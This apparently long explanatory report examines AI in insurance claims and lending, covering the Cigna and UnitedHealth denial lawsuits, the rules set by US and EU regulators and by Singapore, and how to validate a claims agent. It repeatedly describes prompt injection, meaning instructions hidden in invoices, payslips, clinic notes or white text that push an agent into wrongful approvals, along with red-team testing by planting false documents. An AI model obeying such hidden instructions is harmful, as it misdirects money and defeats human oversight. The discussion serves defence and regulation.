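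At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If Cigna's doctors had spent four minutes on each file, as attorneys at the Los Angeles court do with default judgments, they would have needed 20,000 hours. ProPublica cited documents for its figures, so they are stronger evidence than a plaintiff's estimate, but Cigna disputes the conclusion people drew from them.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it used software to reject claims without the individual examination that California law requires (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is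 an "algorithm".

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court dismissed part of the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He let some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of a plan's members. Courthouse News reports that these claims survived because Cigna's own rules call for a doctor to assess whether care is necessary. The judge dismissed all the claims under the provision that lets members sue for unpaid benefits, so the remaining dispute is largely about how Cigna made its decisions.

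By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, down from six. The U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) had given them until October 15 to ask to represent everyone affected in a class action. Both sides then requested more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so the deadline may have changed. None of these filings establishes whether the allegations are true.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

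A second lawsuit concerns patients who needed care after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth breached the patients' insurance agreements by using a program called nH Predict to deny care.

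Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, summarises the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The program at issue compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care that person should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation in 2022. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff.

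UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which nH Predict helps staff plan for a patient's discharge from a nursing facility:

1. The program estimates the length of stay and the help the patient will need afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case.
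3. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor.
4. The doctor applies Medicare's criteria and decides, without relying on nH Predict.

At UnitedHealth, about 2,000 coordinators can approve care but can't deny it, and about 122 doctors can deny it. The company therefore requires further approval for denials, whereas a payment threshold requires it for large approvals.

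Even if this account is accurate and a doctor makes each denial, nH Predict could influence how many patients lose their cover, and how early, by affecting the review date. A doctor can't end a stay on day 19 if the first review takes place on day 30. The denials weren't necessarily wrong, since an earlier review might correctly find that a patient was ready to go home.

Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news outlet STAT, that set a target for 2023. Staff had to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's predictions or risk discipline. That would leave a margin of less than five hours on a 20-day stay if the target applied to each patient, and more room for individual judgment if it applied to an average over many patients. Either way, even staff with medical training would have had a personal reason to agree with the prediction.

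In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how it developed, used and oversaw nH Predict. The company must also produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules, so the case may reveal more about how people used the predictions than about how accurate they were.

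The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new dates. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies any liability. Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

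Neither PxDx nor nH Predict is a language-model agent, so a hidden instruction in a doctor's letter would probably have had no effect on either system. Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports a statement by Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, that naviHealth is not generative AI.

The plaintiffs in both lawsuits allege that doctors were formally responsible for the decisions but had little real influence on them. An approval gate for a claims agent can fail in the same way. If the log records only that a manager approved a decision, a one-second approval looks the same as a ten-minute review, so the insurer also needs to know which documents the manager opened and for how long. Both cases are continuing partly because the insurers had said in writing that medical staff would decide, so an insurer that promises customers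 a human decision should expect them to ask what the human did.

### Error rates and causes

People often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces this to the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those numbers reveal very little about the other denials. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and s the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right result, the share of denials that were wrong, w, lies in this range:

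a × s ≤ w ≤ 1 − a × (1 − s)

The lower limit applies if every denial without an appeal was correct, and the upper limit applies if every one was wrong. Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

| Denials | Appealed | Successful appeals | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
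|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The true share could be almost anything. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but very ill patients may be unable to appeal even when they are right. A successful appeal also doesn't always prove that the first decision was a mistake, because the patient may have sent new evidence. There isn't even a useful lower limit for wrongful approvals, because patients have no reason to appeal when they are paid.

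Field reports are just as weak as evidence of causes. According to the Minnesota court, a US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth, an outside firm, and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both together, the increase could have come from the program, from naviHealth's staff and procedures, or from both. To separate these effects, an investigator would need to compare similar cases with and without the program's prediction.

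An insurer that found a hidden instruction in a paid claim would also find it hard to tell whether the instruction caused the approval. If planted text raises the rate of wrongful approvals from 20% to 25%, it causes only about one in five of the wrongful approvals among claims that contain it, because (25 − 20) ÷ 25 = 20%. Rerunning the claim without the text would help only if the insurer had kept the exact file and could still use the same version of the model.

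## What insurance and financial regulators require

Most rules on AI in insurance protect customers from unfair refusals and leave insurers to guard against their own financial losses. A regulator could also require insurers to keep every claim file and model version, and to test an agent with false documents before it pays any claims, but few rules go that far.

### The US commissioners' bulletin

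In December 2023, US state insurance commissioners adopted a Model Bulletin on AI through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), after a final debate over the word "bias" (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). A model bulletin has no effect until a state issues it, and roughly half the states have done so. Even where issued, it mostly explains how existing insurance law applies to decisions that involve software.

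The bulletin applies to AI agents that handle claims, because it covers AI at every stage of a policy's life. An insurer should have a written programme for managing its AI, with stricter controls where a mistake could do more harm to consumers. Those controls should depend partly on how much people take part in the final decision, but the bulletin doesn't require a person to decide anything. It also calls for attention to the quality and integrity of data, but doesn't mention prompt injection or documents written to mislead a model.

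The main risk the bulletin addresses is an "adverse consumer outcome", meaning a decision that harms a consumer and breaks insurance standards. In the water-damage claim, refusing to pay the household the $1,200 it is owed would probably count. Paying the household $4,800 would not count, because only the insurer would lose money.

### A questionnaire for examiners

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafted a questionnaire so that state examiners could check how insurers were managing AI risks. It was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the working group changed the name to reduce confusion about the questionnaire's purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

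Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, tested it from March to September 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers separately. Version 5.0, the August 2026 draft in the NAIC working group's papers, has four parts.

| Part | What the insurer reports | What an examiner could learn about a claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each area of business, and how many models affect consumers directly or have a material financial impact | That a generative or agentic model helps to decide claims |
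| B | Who is responsible for AI, how the insurer tests it, and how it oversees suppliers | Whether a person takes part, and how the insurer finds and corrects errors |
| C | The purpose, limits and last test date of each high-risk model | Whether the agent supports, augments or automates decisions |
| D | The types of data each model uses and where they come from | Which data come from outside suppliers |

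The draft defines agentic AI as systems that can pursue objectives over several steps without human input at each one, which describes the claims agent well. Part B includes questions about whether there is a "human in the loop" and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. An insurer could truthfully answer that nobody looks at a claim before the agent pays it, and the supplement would not forbid the practice.

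None of the questions mentions manipulated inputs. The closest are in Part C, where the insurer describes a model's limitations, such as inputs unlike its training data, and how it tests the model for accuracy, drift and discrimination. The household's false addendum looks like any other page in a claim file, so a test for unusual data would probably miss it. Part D lists 24 types of data, from aerial photographs to weather, but has no row for repair invoices or claimants' letters. These documents, the agent's most dangerous input, would appear only if the examiner added them under "other".

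Examiners may add it, because the instructions tell them to tailor the questions. Part B also covers how an insurer assesses an AI system's autonomy and the "reversibility" of its actions. An examiner who followed up on this would soon ask about the payment tool, because an insurer has trouble recovering money once a household has spent it on a new floor.

Wrongful approvals can also come in through the columns on financial impact in Part A. A loss is material if it is large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. Suppose the threshold is $10 million, an invented figure. Overpayments of $3,600 would reach it after:

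10,000,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2,778 claims

An insurer that counted only its likely losses from manipulation could leave the agent out. An agent that pays 10,000 claims a month at $1,200 each handles $12 million, so an insurer that counted all the money the agent could misdirect would exceed the threshold within a month. The draft is mainly concerned with inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and counting all the money fits that definition better. However, the draft lets insurers set their own thresholds if they explain them.

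The wording of version 5.0 is not final. NAIC (2026) scheduled a month of public comment on it in September, 14 days of comment on version 6.0 in October, and a decision on adopting version 7.0 at the autumn meeting. NAIC's *2026 Charges*, the working group's list of tasks and meetings, lists that meeting for November 16.

### What the regulators heard about agents

The working group had already heard a presentation on agentic AI from the company Lazarus AI in July 2025 (NAIC, 2025). In an August 2026 talk, Imsirovic said regulators should expect evidence that the insurer has tested an agent's permissions, can return the process to a safe state, and has given someone the authority to override the agent. The level of approval should depend on the action, because looking up a policy is much less serious than issuing a payment.

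Imsirovic also warned that approval of a model may not cover the system built around it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times as much computation, without any retraining.

When Imsirovic asks insurers how they govern AI, they most often answer that a person is in the loop. They mostly say this in conversation, and Imsirovic has seen little documentation. This should worry regulators, because many caseworkers and doctors in the experiments on human review followed wrong advice.

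Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared an agent to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada was more concerned about failures that could destroy a company. He contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which staff can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to save space. A series of small wrongful payments fits neither example. The insurer could survive each one, but it would have to notice the error before it could try to recover the money.

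### The dispute over scope

Trade associations disputed which systems the questionnaire should cover. At a working group meeting in December 2025, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) suggested leaving out algorithms that don't make decisions autonomously. Amanda Theisen of Iowa replied that such algorithms still influence decisions and should stay in. Block agreed, and the working group kept the algorithms in, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2025).

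The difference is large for claims. Under ACLI's proposal, an insurer could have left out an agent like Allianz's Project Nemo, where an employee makes the payment decision. The regulators had the better argument, because the questionnaire would then have missed agents whose wrong recommendations mislead the people who decide.

However, the columns on direct consumer impact in version 5.0 cover models that augment or automate a decision but not those that only support one. Suppose an agent summarises the water-damage claim, leaves out the slow leak and recommends nothing. The insurer would count the agent in its total number of AI systems but could leave it out of the consumer columns, even though a manager who relied on the summary would still pay $4,800.

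ACLI also wanted to keep financial matters out of the questionnaire because the Model Bulletin deals with outcomes for consumers. This mattered most for wrongful approvals, which a questionnaire about harm to consumers would have left out. Daniel Mathis of Iowa answered that financial examinations already cover how a company governs itself, and Matt Gendron of Rhode Island said that financial risk and harm to consumers are inseparable. In written comments to NAIC, ACLI proposed a separate tool for financial examinations as a compromise. If written, that tool could have covered wrongful approvals just as well.

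The property insurers' association, APCIA, proposed concentrating on high-risk systems, meaning those that might affect consumers or a company's finances, or that act without human involvement. An agent that pays claims would meet all three criteria. The proposal is reasonable, because examiners who have to read about hundreds of harmless tools have less time for dangerous ones.

Other objections were about how regulators would use the questionnaire:

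- APCIA feared that sensitive answers would become public if states used the tool outside formal examinations. The working group removed references to reviews of products and policy forms, where confidentiality is weaker.
- APCIA also expected repeated requests from different states, according to February minutes from NAIC (2026). Regulators may accept an earlier answer if it is still current.
- In a joint letter, eight trade associations, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA, wanted to comment on a third draft before any state began the pilot.

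The regulators went ahead despite the criticism. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, December 2025) reported that ten insurers were due to take part. According to the February minutes, the working group kept the pilot broad on purpose so that the states could use what they learned to narrow the questions. It also added wording clarifying that the governance questions create no new requirements. But under the pilot plan (NAIC, 2026), each state can still take other action on AI during the pilot.

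A second NAIC group is working on a plan to register certain suppliers of data and models that insurers use in ways that directly affect consumers, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). This matters because many insurers will buy their agents from other companies. The group was considering industry comments that might narrow the plan.

### State laws on refusals

Some state lawmakers want binding rules, and these are mostly about refusals. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers, has worked on a model act on insurers' use of AI. September 2025 minutes from NAIC (2025) describe a draft with these duties:

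- The insurer must record the basis for a denial, including any information from an AI system.
- The denial notice must state that AI was not the only basis for the decision.
- The notice must tell the claimant whom to contact and how to get more information.
- The insurer's claims manual must explain how it uses AI and complies with the act.

Only the last duty would apply when an insurer approves a claim. If the agent refused to pay for the rot, the insurer could not rely on AI alone and would have to record the reasons, but the draft would require neither if the agent wrongly paid for it. ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025), whose members make up most of the US insurance industry, pointed out in a letter to NCOIL that the draft is based on a bill that failed in Florida.

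California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical question, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rest solely on group data. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically.

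SB 1120 doesn't apply to property claims, such as one for a burst pipe, and it doesn't stop software from approving care. A clinic that hid an instruction to approve treatment in its notes could therefore get the treatment authorised without a doctor at the insurer reading them. The law also doesn't set a minimum time for the doctor's review. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, might satisfy a rule that a doctor must decide but still breach the duty to consider the individual patient.

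Texas and Arizona passed similar limits on automated medical denials in 2025. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, also require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

Colorado regulates AI through the data it uses. Since November 2023, it has required life insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit histories, to set up a framework for governance and risk management, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. The rule is meant to address unfair discrimination, so it has little bearing on fraud, such as a repairer lying about a floor. NAIC's members disagree about whether every state needs a binding law on AI. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, said that moving forward with one now "may be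 premature" and preferred to learn from the bulletin and the questionnaire first.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress had passed no law to replace them by June 2026. That month, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating more. State insurance laws have extra protection because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law doesn't override them unless it specifically concerns insurance.

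### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, so a claims agent's status depends on whether Annex III covers it. The Annex's insurance entry covers AI intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. It does not cover home, motor, travel or pet insurance, so the agent in the water-damage claim falls outside it.

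A health insurer's claims agent is harder to classify, but on an ordinary reading the Act's entry on risk assessment and pricing does not cover it. Insurers normally assess risk and set prices before the contract, when they decide whether to cover someone and what to charge. A claims agent decides whether the company owes money under an existing contract. The Act's preamble explains the entry by referring to financial exclusion and discrimination, which also points to the sale of cover. Someone could argue that judging a patient's illness, or the chance that a claim is fraudulent, is a kind of risk assessment, but this gives no role to the word "pricing".

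Claim approval could still come under the Act in two ways. First, if a health insurer used the agent's findings to set a customer's next premium, the agent would be helping with pricing, which the Act covers. Second, another entry covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, including healthcare. The word "grant" plainly covers approvals, and a private company that decides claims for a public health scheme might come under this entry.

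The Act also treats AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. An agent that reads payslips and recommends personal loans would normally be covered. Erste Bank's prototype checks applications from companies, so it would not be.

For the systems it covers, the Act deals with manipulated inputs more directly than any of the US rules. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their output by exploiting their weaknesses. The security measures must, where appropriate, address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An instruction hidden in a payslip fits that description, and a false record formatted to look like the bank's own probably does too. An ordinary forged payslip fits less well, because it would also deceive a person and doesn't exploit a weakness specific to the model.

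Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

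A home or pet insurer outside the AI Act's list must still follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which many injury claims contain.

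Straight-through processing is therefore legal in some circumstances, but the customer usually has the right to have a person review the decision afterwards. This right helps a household whose claim the agent wrongly refused. A household that was wrongly paid $4,800 has no reason to use it, and the insurer can't use it because it belongs to the customer.

Under section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may decide a claim by automated means if it grants what the customer asked for. This exemption makes sense for privacy, because a customer whose request is granted doesn't need protection from the decision. But it also means that a German insurer can pay a pet owner's claim in full without a person reviewing it, even if the evidence is poor.

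In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which widened the meaning of the term. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan. A bank then refused to lend, and SCHUFA argued unsuccessfully that the bank had made the decision.

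The SCHUFA ruling weakens the defence that a person always makes the final decision. If managers almost always followed a claims agent's recommendation, a refused claimant could argue that the agent had in effect made the decision. This argument is easiest to make when another company runs the agent, as SCHUFA was separate from the bank. When the insurer runs the agent, the argument depends on whether the manager was meaningfully involved, and EU data protection authorities don't count a token review as human involvement.

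### Supervisors and digital resilience in the EU

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed the gap in the AI Act with an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. These include most claims agents. The opinion sets out what national supervisors should expect under the existing rules on insurers' governance, including fair treatment of customers, good data, records, explanations, human oversight and secure systems, but it creates no new law. The expectations grow with the risk, as in the NAIC bulletin. A supervisor could use the opinion to ask how an insurer protects its agent from false documents, but the opinion doesn't require a person to approve each payment.

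The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025. Its rules, which aren't specific to AI, require firms to protect and test their computer systems, oversee their technology suppliers, and report major incidents to their supervisor. An incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of those systems and harms, among other things, the authenticity or integrity of data.

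Prompt injection could meet that definition. If a hidden instruction in the repairer's invoice led the agent to write "approved" into the system of record, an outsider would have corrupted the insurer's data. The repairer's lie about the rot would not be an incident, because the systems worked as they should on false evidence. The false addendum falls between these cases, and an insurer could call it fraud and report nothing to the supervisor that deals with technology.

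Small attacks would rarely count as major incidents. One test is a loss of more than €100,000, which would take 28 overpayments of €3,600 each. Firms have to add up repeated incidents with the same cause, so small attacks could become reportable if a successful wording spread among claimants and the insurer recognised the connection.

### What bank regulators expect

In SR 11-7, a letter issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve called on banks to list their models, have independent staff test them, and monitor their performance. The letter was the main US guidance on models in banking until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

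A statistical formula that scores loan applicants is therefore covered, but an agent that reads their bank statements and recommends a decision is not, although outsiders can manipulate the agent far more easily. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly, so an examiner can criticise a bank that lets an untested agent approve loans, but cannot cite a text written specifically for such agents. Neither letter applies directly to insurers.

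Other lending rules do protect against wrongful approvals. US mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith finding that a borrower can repay, and must verify income or assets with reasonably reliable third-party records. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment shows the borrower is likely to repay. The lender must check the information used in the assessment, if necessary against documents it can verify independently. If the assessment is automated, the consumer can ask for a person to review it.

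These lending duties predate AI agents and apply however the lender makes its decision. A bank remains responsible for an unaffordable loan even if a hidden instruction in the application caused the approval. Lawmakers regulate loan approvals because a bad loan can ruin the borrower, whereas an overpaid insurance claim leaves the claimant better off. But a bank that follows the rules can still be deceived by a forged document. The rules treat an employer's payslip as a third-party record even if the applicant supplies it, so a bank that wants independent evidence has to get it from the employer or the tax authority.

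### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has more specific guidance on agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the technology and media industries, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, including insurance. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before they start using it, and require a person's approval at set points, including before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as payments. It also treats prompt injection as a security threat and warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

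By that standard, the insurer in the water-damage claim would need a good reason for letting its agent pay anything below $5,000 on its own. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, proposed its own guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The draft covers AI agents as well as older kinds of AI and would apply to all financial institutions.

### Refusals and approvals compared

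The next table shows how much each rule would help with the water-damage claim if the insurer were subject to it. The table includes lending rules for contrast.

| Rule | Reaches the home claims agent? | Mentions manipulated inputs? | Requires a person? | Guards against wrongful approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Bulletin | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, version 5.0 | Yes | No | No, but has a question about it | Only through financial impact |
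| NCOIL draft act | Yes | No | AI can't be the only basis for a denial | No |
| California SB 1120 | No, medical care only | No | For denying, delaying or changing care | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Yes | Oversight, but not of each decision | Yes, where it applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | If the decision is fully automated | No | Usually, if the customer asks | No |
| EIOPA opinion | Yes | Only as part of security | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Partly |
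| DORA | Yes | Only as attacks on data or systems | No | Partly |
| SR 26-2 | No | No | No | Not for agents |
| US and EU lending rules | No, loans only | No, but lenders must verify information | In the EU, if the consumer asks | Yes |
| Singapore's agent framework | Yes, but voluntary | Yes | For high-stakes actions | Yes |

The rules that require a person to decide apply to denials, and the rules on manipulation are either voluntary or don't cover home insurance claims. An opposing party who wants a claim denied therefore faces more legal obstacles than a claimant who wants it paid. Under the NCOIL draft, the plumber's misleading letter could not by itself lead the agent to deny the claim, because something other than AI would have to support the decision. The draft would not require such support if the household's addendum led the agent to pay.

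There is good reason to treat refusals and approvals differently. A household whose claim is refused may be unable to repair its home, and it knows less about insurance than the insurer does. An insurer that overpays loses its own money and can decide how much to spend on preventing overpayment. Requiring a person to check every approval would also delay payment to the many honest households.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the insurer doesn't bear the loss alone. It can pass the cost on to other policyholders through higher premiums. A law that makes only refusals expensive also changes what the insurer does with doubtful claims. Let c be the cost of having a person review a refusal, A the amount claimed and q the chance that the claim is invalid. If the review always finds the truth, the insurer saves money by paying the claim without one whenever:

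q × A < c

Suppose a doctor's review costs $100 and a quarter of the doubtful claims are invalid. Paying any doubtful claim below $400 is then cheaper than having a doctor examine it, and people who discovered this could keep their false claims small. Paying the $3,600 in the water-damage claim without review has an expected loss of $900, so review would be worthwhile.

Part B of NAIC's supplement includes a question on how the insurer tracks complaints about AI, and those complaints will mostly be about refusals. Ordinary claims rules also produce more records of refusals than of approvals. In California, an insurer that denies any part of a claim must give its reasons in writing. On a $4,800 claim where the agent correctly pays $1,200, the insurer must explain why it left out the other $3,600, but it would have no denial to explain if the agent wrongly paid the full amount.

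Rules on insurers' finances and on fraud fill part of the gap. California insurers will have to assess how AI and cyber threats could affect their long-term finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). A regulator could use that assessment to ask what a widely shared attack on a claims agent would cost. But small, steady overpayments might never threaten a large insurer's survival.

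California also requires insurers to run units that investigate suspected fraud, to train claims staff to recognise it, and to refer cases to the state. These duties rely on someone at the company reading the claim and becoming suspicious. With straight-through processing, the trained staff never see a claim unless the agent flags it.

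## How validation and audit apply to a claims agent

When no trained employee reads a claim before the agent pays it, the insurer needs other evidence that its payments are right. Banks have long gathered such evidence about credit scores and pricing formulas through model risk management, in which they list the models they rely on, validate and monitor them, and control how staff use them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the current US version, from April 2026. The guidance excludes AI agents, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a plan to ask banks how they use AI, including agents.

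Most of these methods still make sense for an agent that decides the water-damage claim. But they are mainly designed to find errors that come from bad assumptions, poor data or changing conditions, and a claims agent also has to deal with people who want it to make errors.

### The inventory and the people who check it

A model inventory lists every model a firm uses, with enough detail to judge its risks. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and excludes simple rule-based software. A claims agent fits this definition badly. Whether the household gets $1,200 or $4,800 depends on the language model, the prompt, the software that extracts text from the invoice, the available tools and the approval gate. The code that calculates the payment may be the insurer's best protection, but it wouldn't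 count as a model.

According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic drew the boundary more widely in the August talk, to include the prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions. An insurer's inventory should give a version number for each of these, and record which decisions the agent affects and how much it can do alone.

In banking, validators should be independent of the people who build the model. The Federal Reserve wants them to have the expertise to criticise it and the standing to get it changed. Independence matters even more for a claims agent, because builders who see the test attacks can adjust the prompt until the agent passes. Its score is then a poor guide to how it would handle other attacks. Validators should keep some attacks secret and write new ones after the builders have finished. Many insurers would need outside help with this, because people who are good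 at checking credit formulas may not be good at deceiving a language model.

### Back-testing on old claims

In a back-test, a firm runs a model on past cases and compares the model's answers with what happened. A bank can compare old credit scores with which borrowers later defaulted. An insurer could run its agent on 2,000 closed water-damage claims, after removing the adjuster's decision and any later documents that reveal the answer.

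Back-testing on closed claims is a good way to measure the agent's ordinary errors on the insurer's own paperwork. But a closed claim shows only what the adjuster paid, and nobody may have found out what caused the damage. Suppose adjusters overpaid 60 of the 2,000 claims in the back-test because they believed a dishonest repairer. An agent that believed the same repairer would match the record on all 60, and the back-test would count those mistakes as correct decisions. Experts could correct for this by deciding a sample of the claims afresh.

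Back-testing on old claims also doesn't test an agent against an adaptive attacker. The people who wrote those claims were trying to persuade a human adjuster, so the files include exaggeration and forged invoices but probably very little text aimed at a language model. An agent could pass the back-test perfectly and still follow instructions hidden in a new claim.

The insurer can plant false documents in copies of old claim files and run the agent on both the original and altered versions. That would at least test attacks on realistic claims, including difficult ones, but the result depends on how good the planted documents are.

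### Updates, suppliers and monitoring

Change control means that nobody alters a model in use without a record, a test and an approval. With a credit formula, it is usually obvious when someone has changed it. A claims agent can start behaving differently because the supplier updated the model under the same name, or because an employee added a sentence to the prompt. Neither looks like a new model, so the validators might never hear about it. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes require another review. For the invented insurer, the list might look like this:

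| Change | What could go wrong | What to do before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier updates the model | Errors and resistance to attacks both change | Repeat the back-test and all attack tests |
| Someone edits the prompt | The agent starts rejecting honest corrections | Test honest files as well as attacks |
| New software extracts the text | White text that the old software dropped reaches the model | Test files with hidden text |
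| The agent gets a new tool | A successful attack can do more damage | Test the permissions and recalculate the largest loss |
| The insurer raises the payment limit | Each false claim becomes more profitable | Recalculate losses and approve the limit again |

Suppliers often offer a fixed, dated version of a model but eventually retire it, so the insurer needs a contract that gives it notice of updates and the right to test them. Imsirovic warned that such terms can be hard to obtain.

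The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate the models they buy even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. This is feasible for an agent because testers can attack it without seeing its code. Imsirovic pointed out that if many companies rely on one supplier, a single weakness can affect them all, a problem that no single insurer can see. A letter that fools one insurer's agent might then work on several others.

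Monitoring, which looks for changes in a model's results over time, is better at finding concentrated attacks than scattered ones. Suppose the agent pays 10,000 claims a month, with an average of $1,200 and a standard deviation of $2,500 (all invented figures). The standard deviation of the monthly total is:

2,500 × √10,000 = $250,000

If 100 manipulated claims each add $3,600, total payments rise by $360,000, or 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But if 50 of those claims come from one repairer who handles 200 claims a month, that repairer's total rises by $180,000, about five times its standard deviation of roughly $35,000. The insurer would notice this if it tracked payments by repairer, but it could still miss 100 households acting separately.

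Internal auditors then check whether the firm does all this properly. The Federal Reserve says they should generally judge whether the validators' work is rigorous rather than repeat it. An auditor could pick a $1,200 payment and try to reconstruct it from the logs. Imsirovic also suggested asking for an example of a case in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. If an insurer can't find one among 120,000 claims a year, its reviewers probably aren't scrutinizing the agent's decisions.

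### What a clean security test proves

Suppose the validators plant false documents in 60 claim files and the agent never overpays. The true success rate of such attacks, p, could still be above zero. If it were 5%, there would be a 4.6% chance of seeing no success in 60 independent tests (0.95⁶⁰). Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the rate that would produce n clean tests only 5% of the time:

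(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

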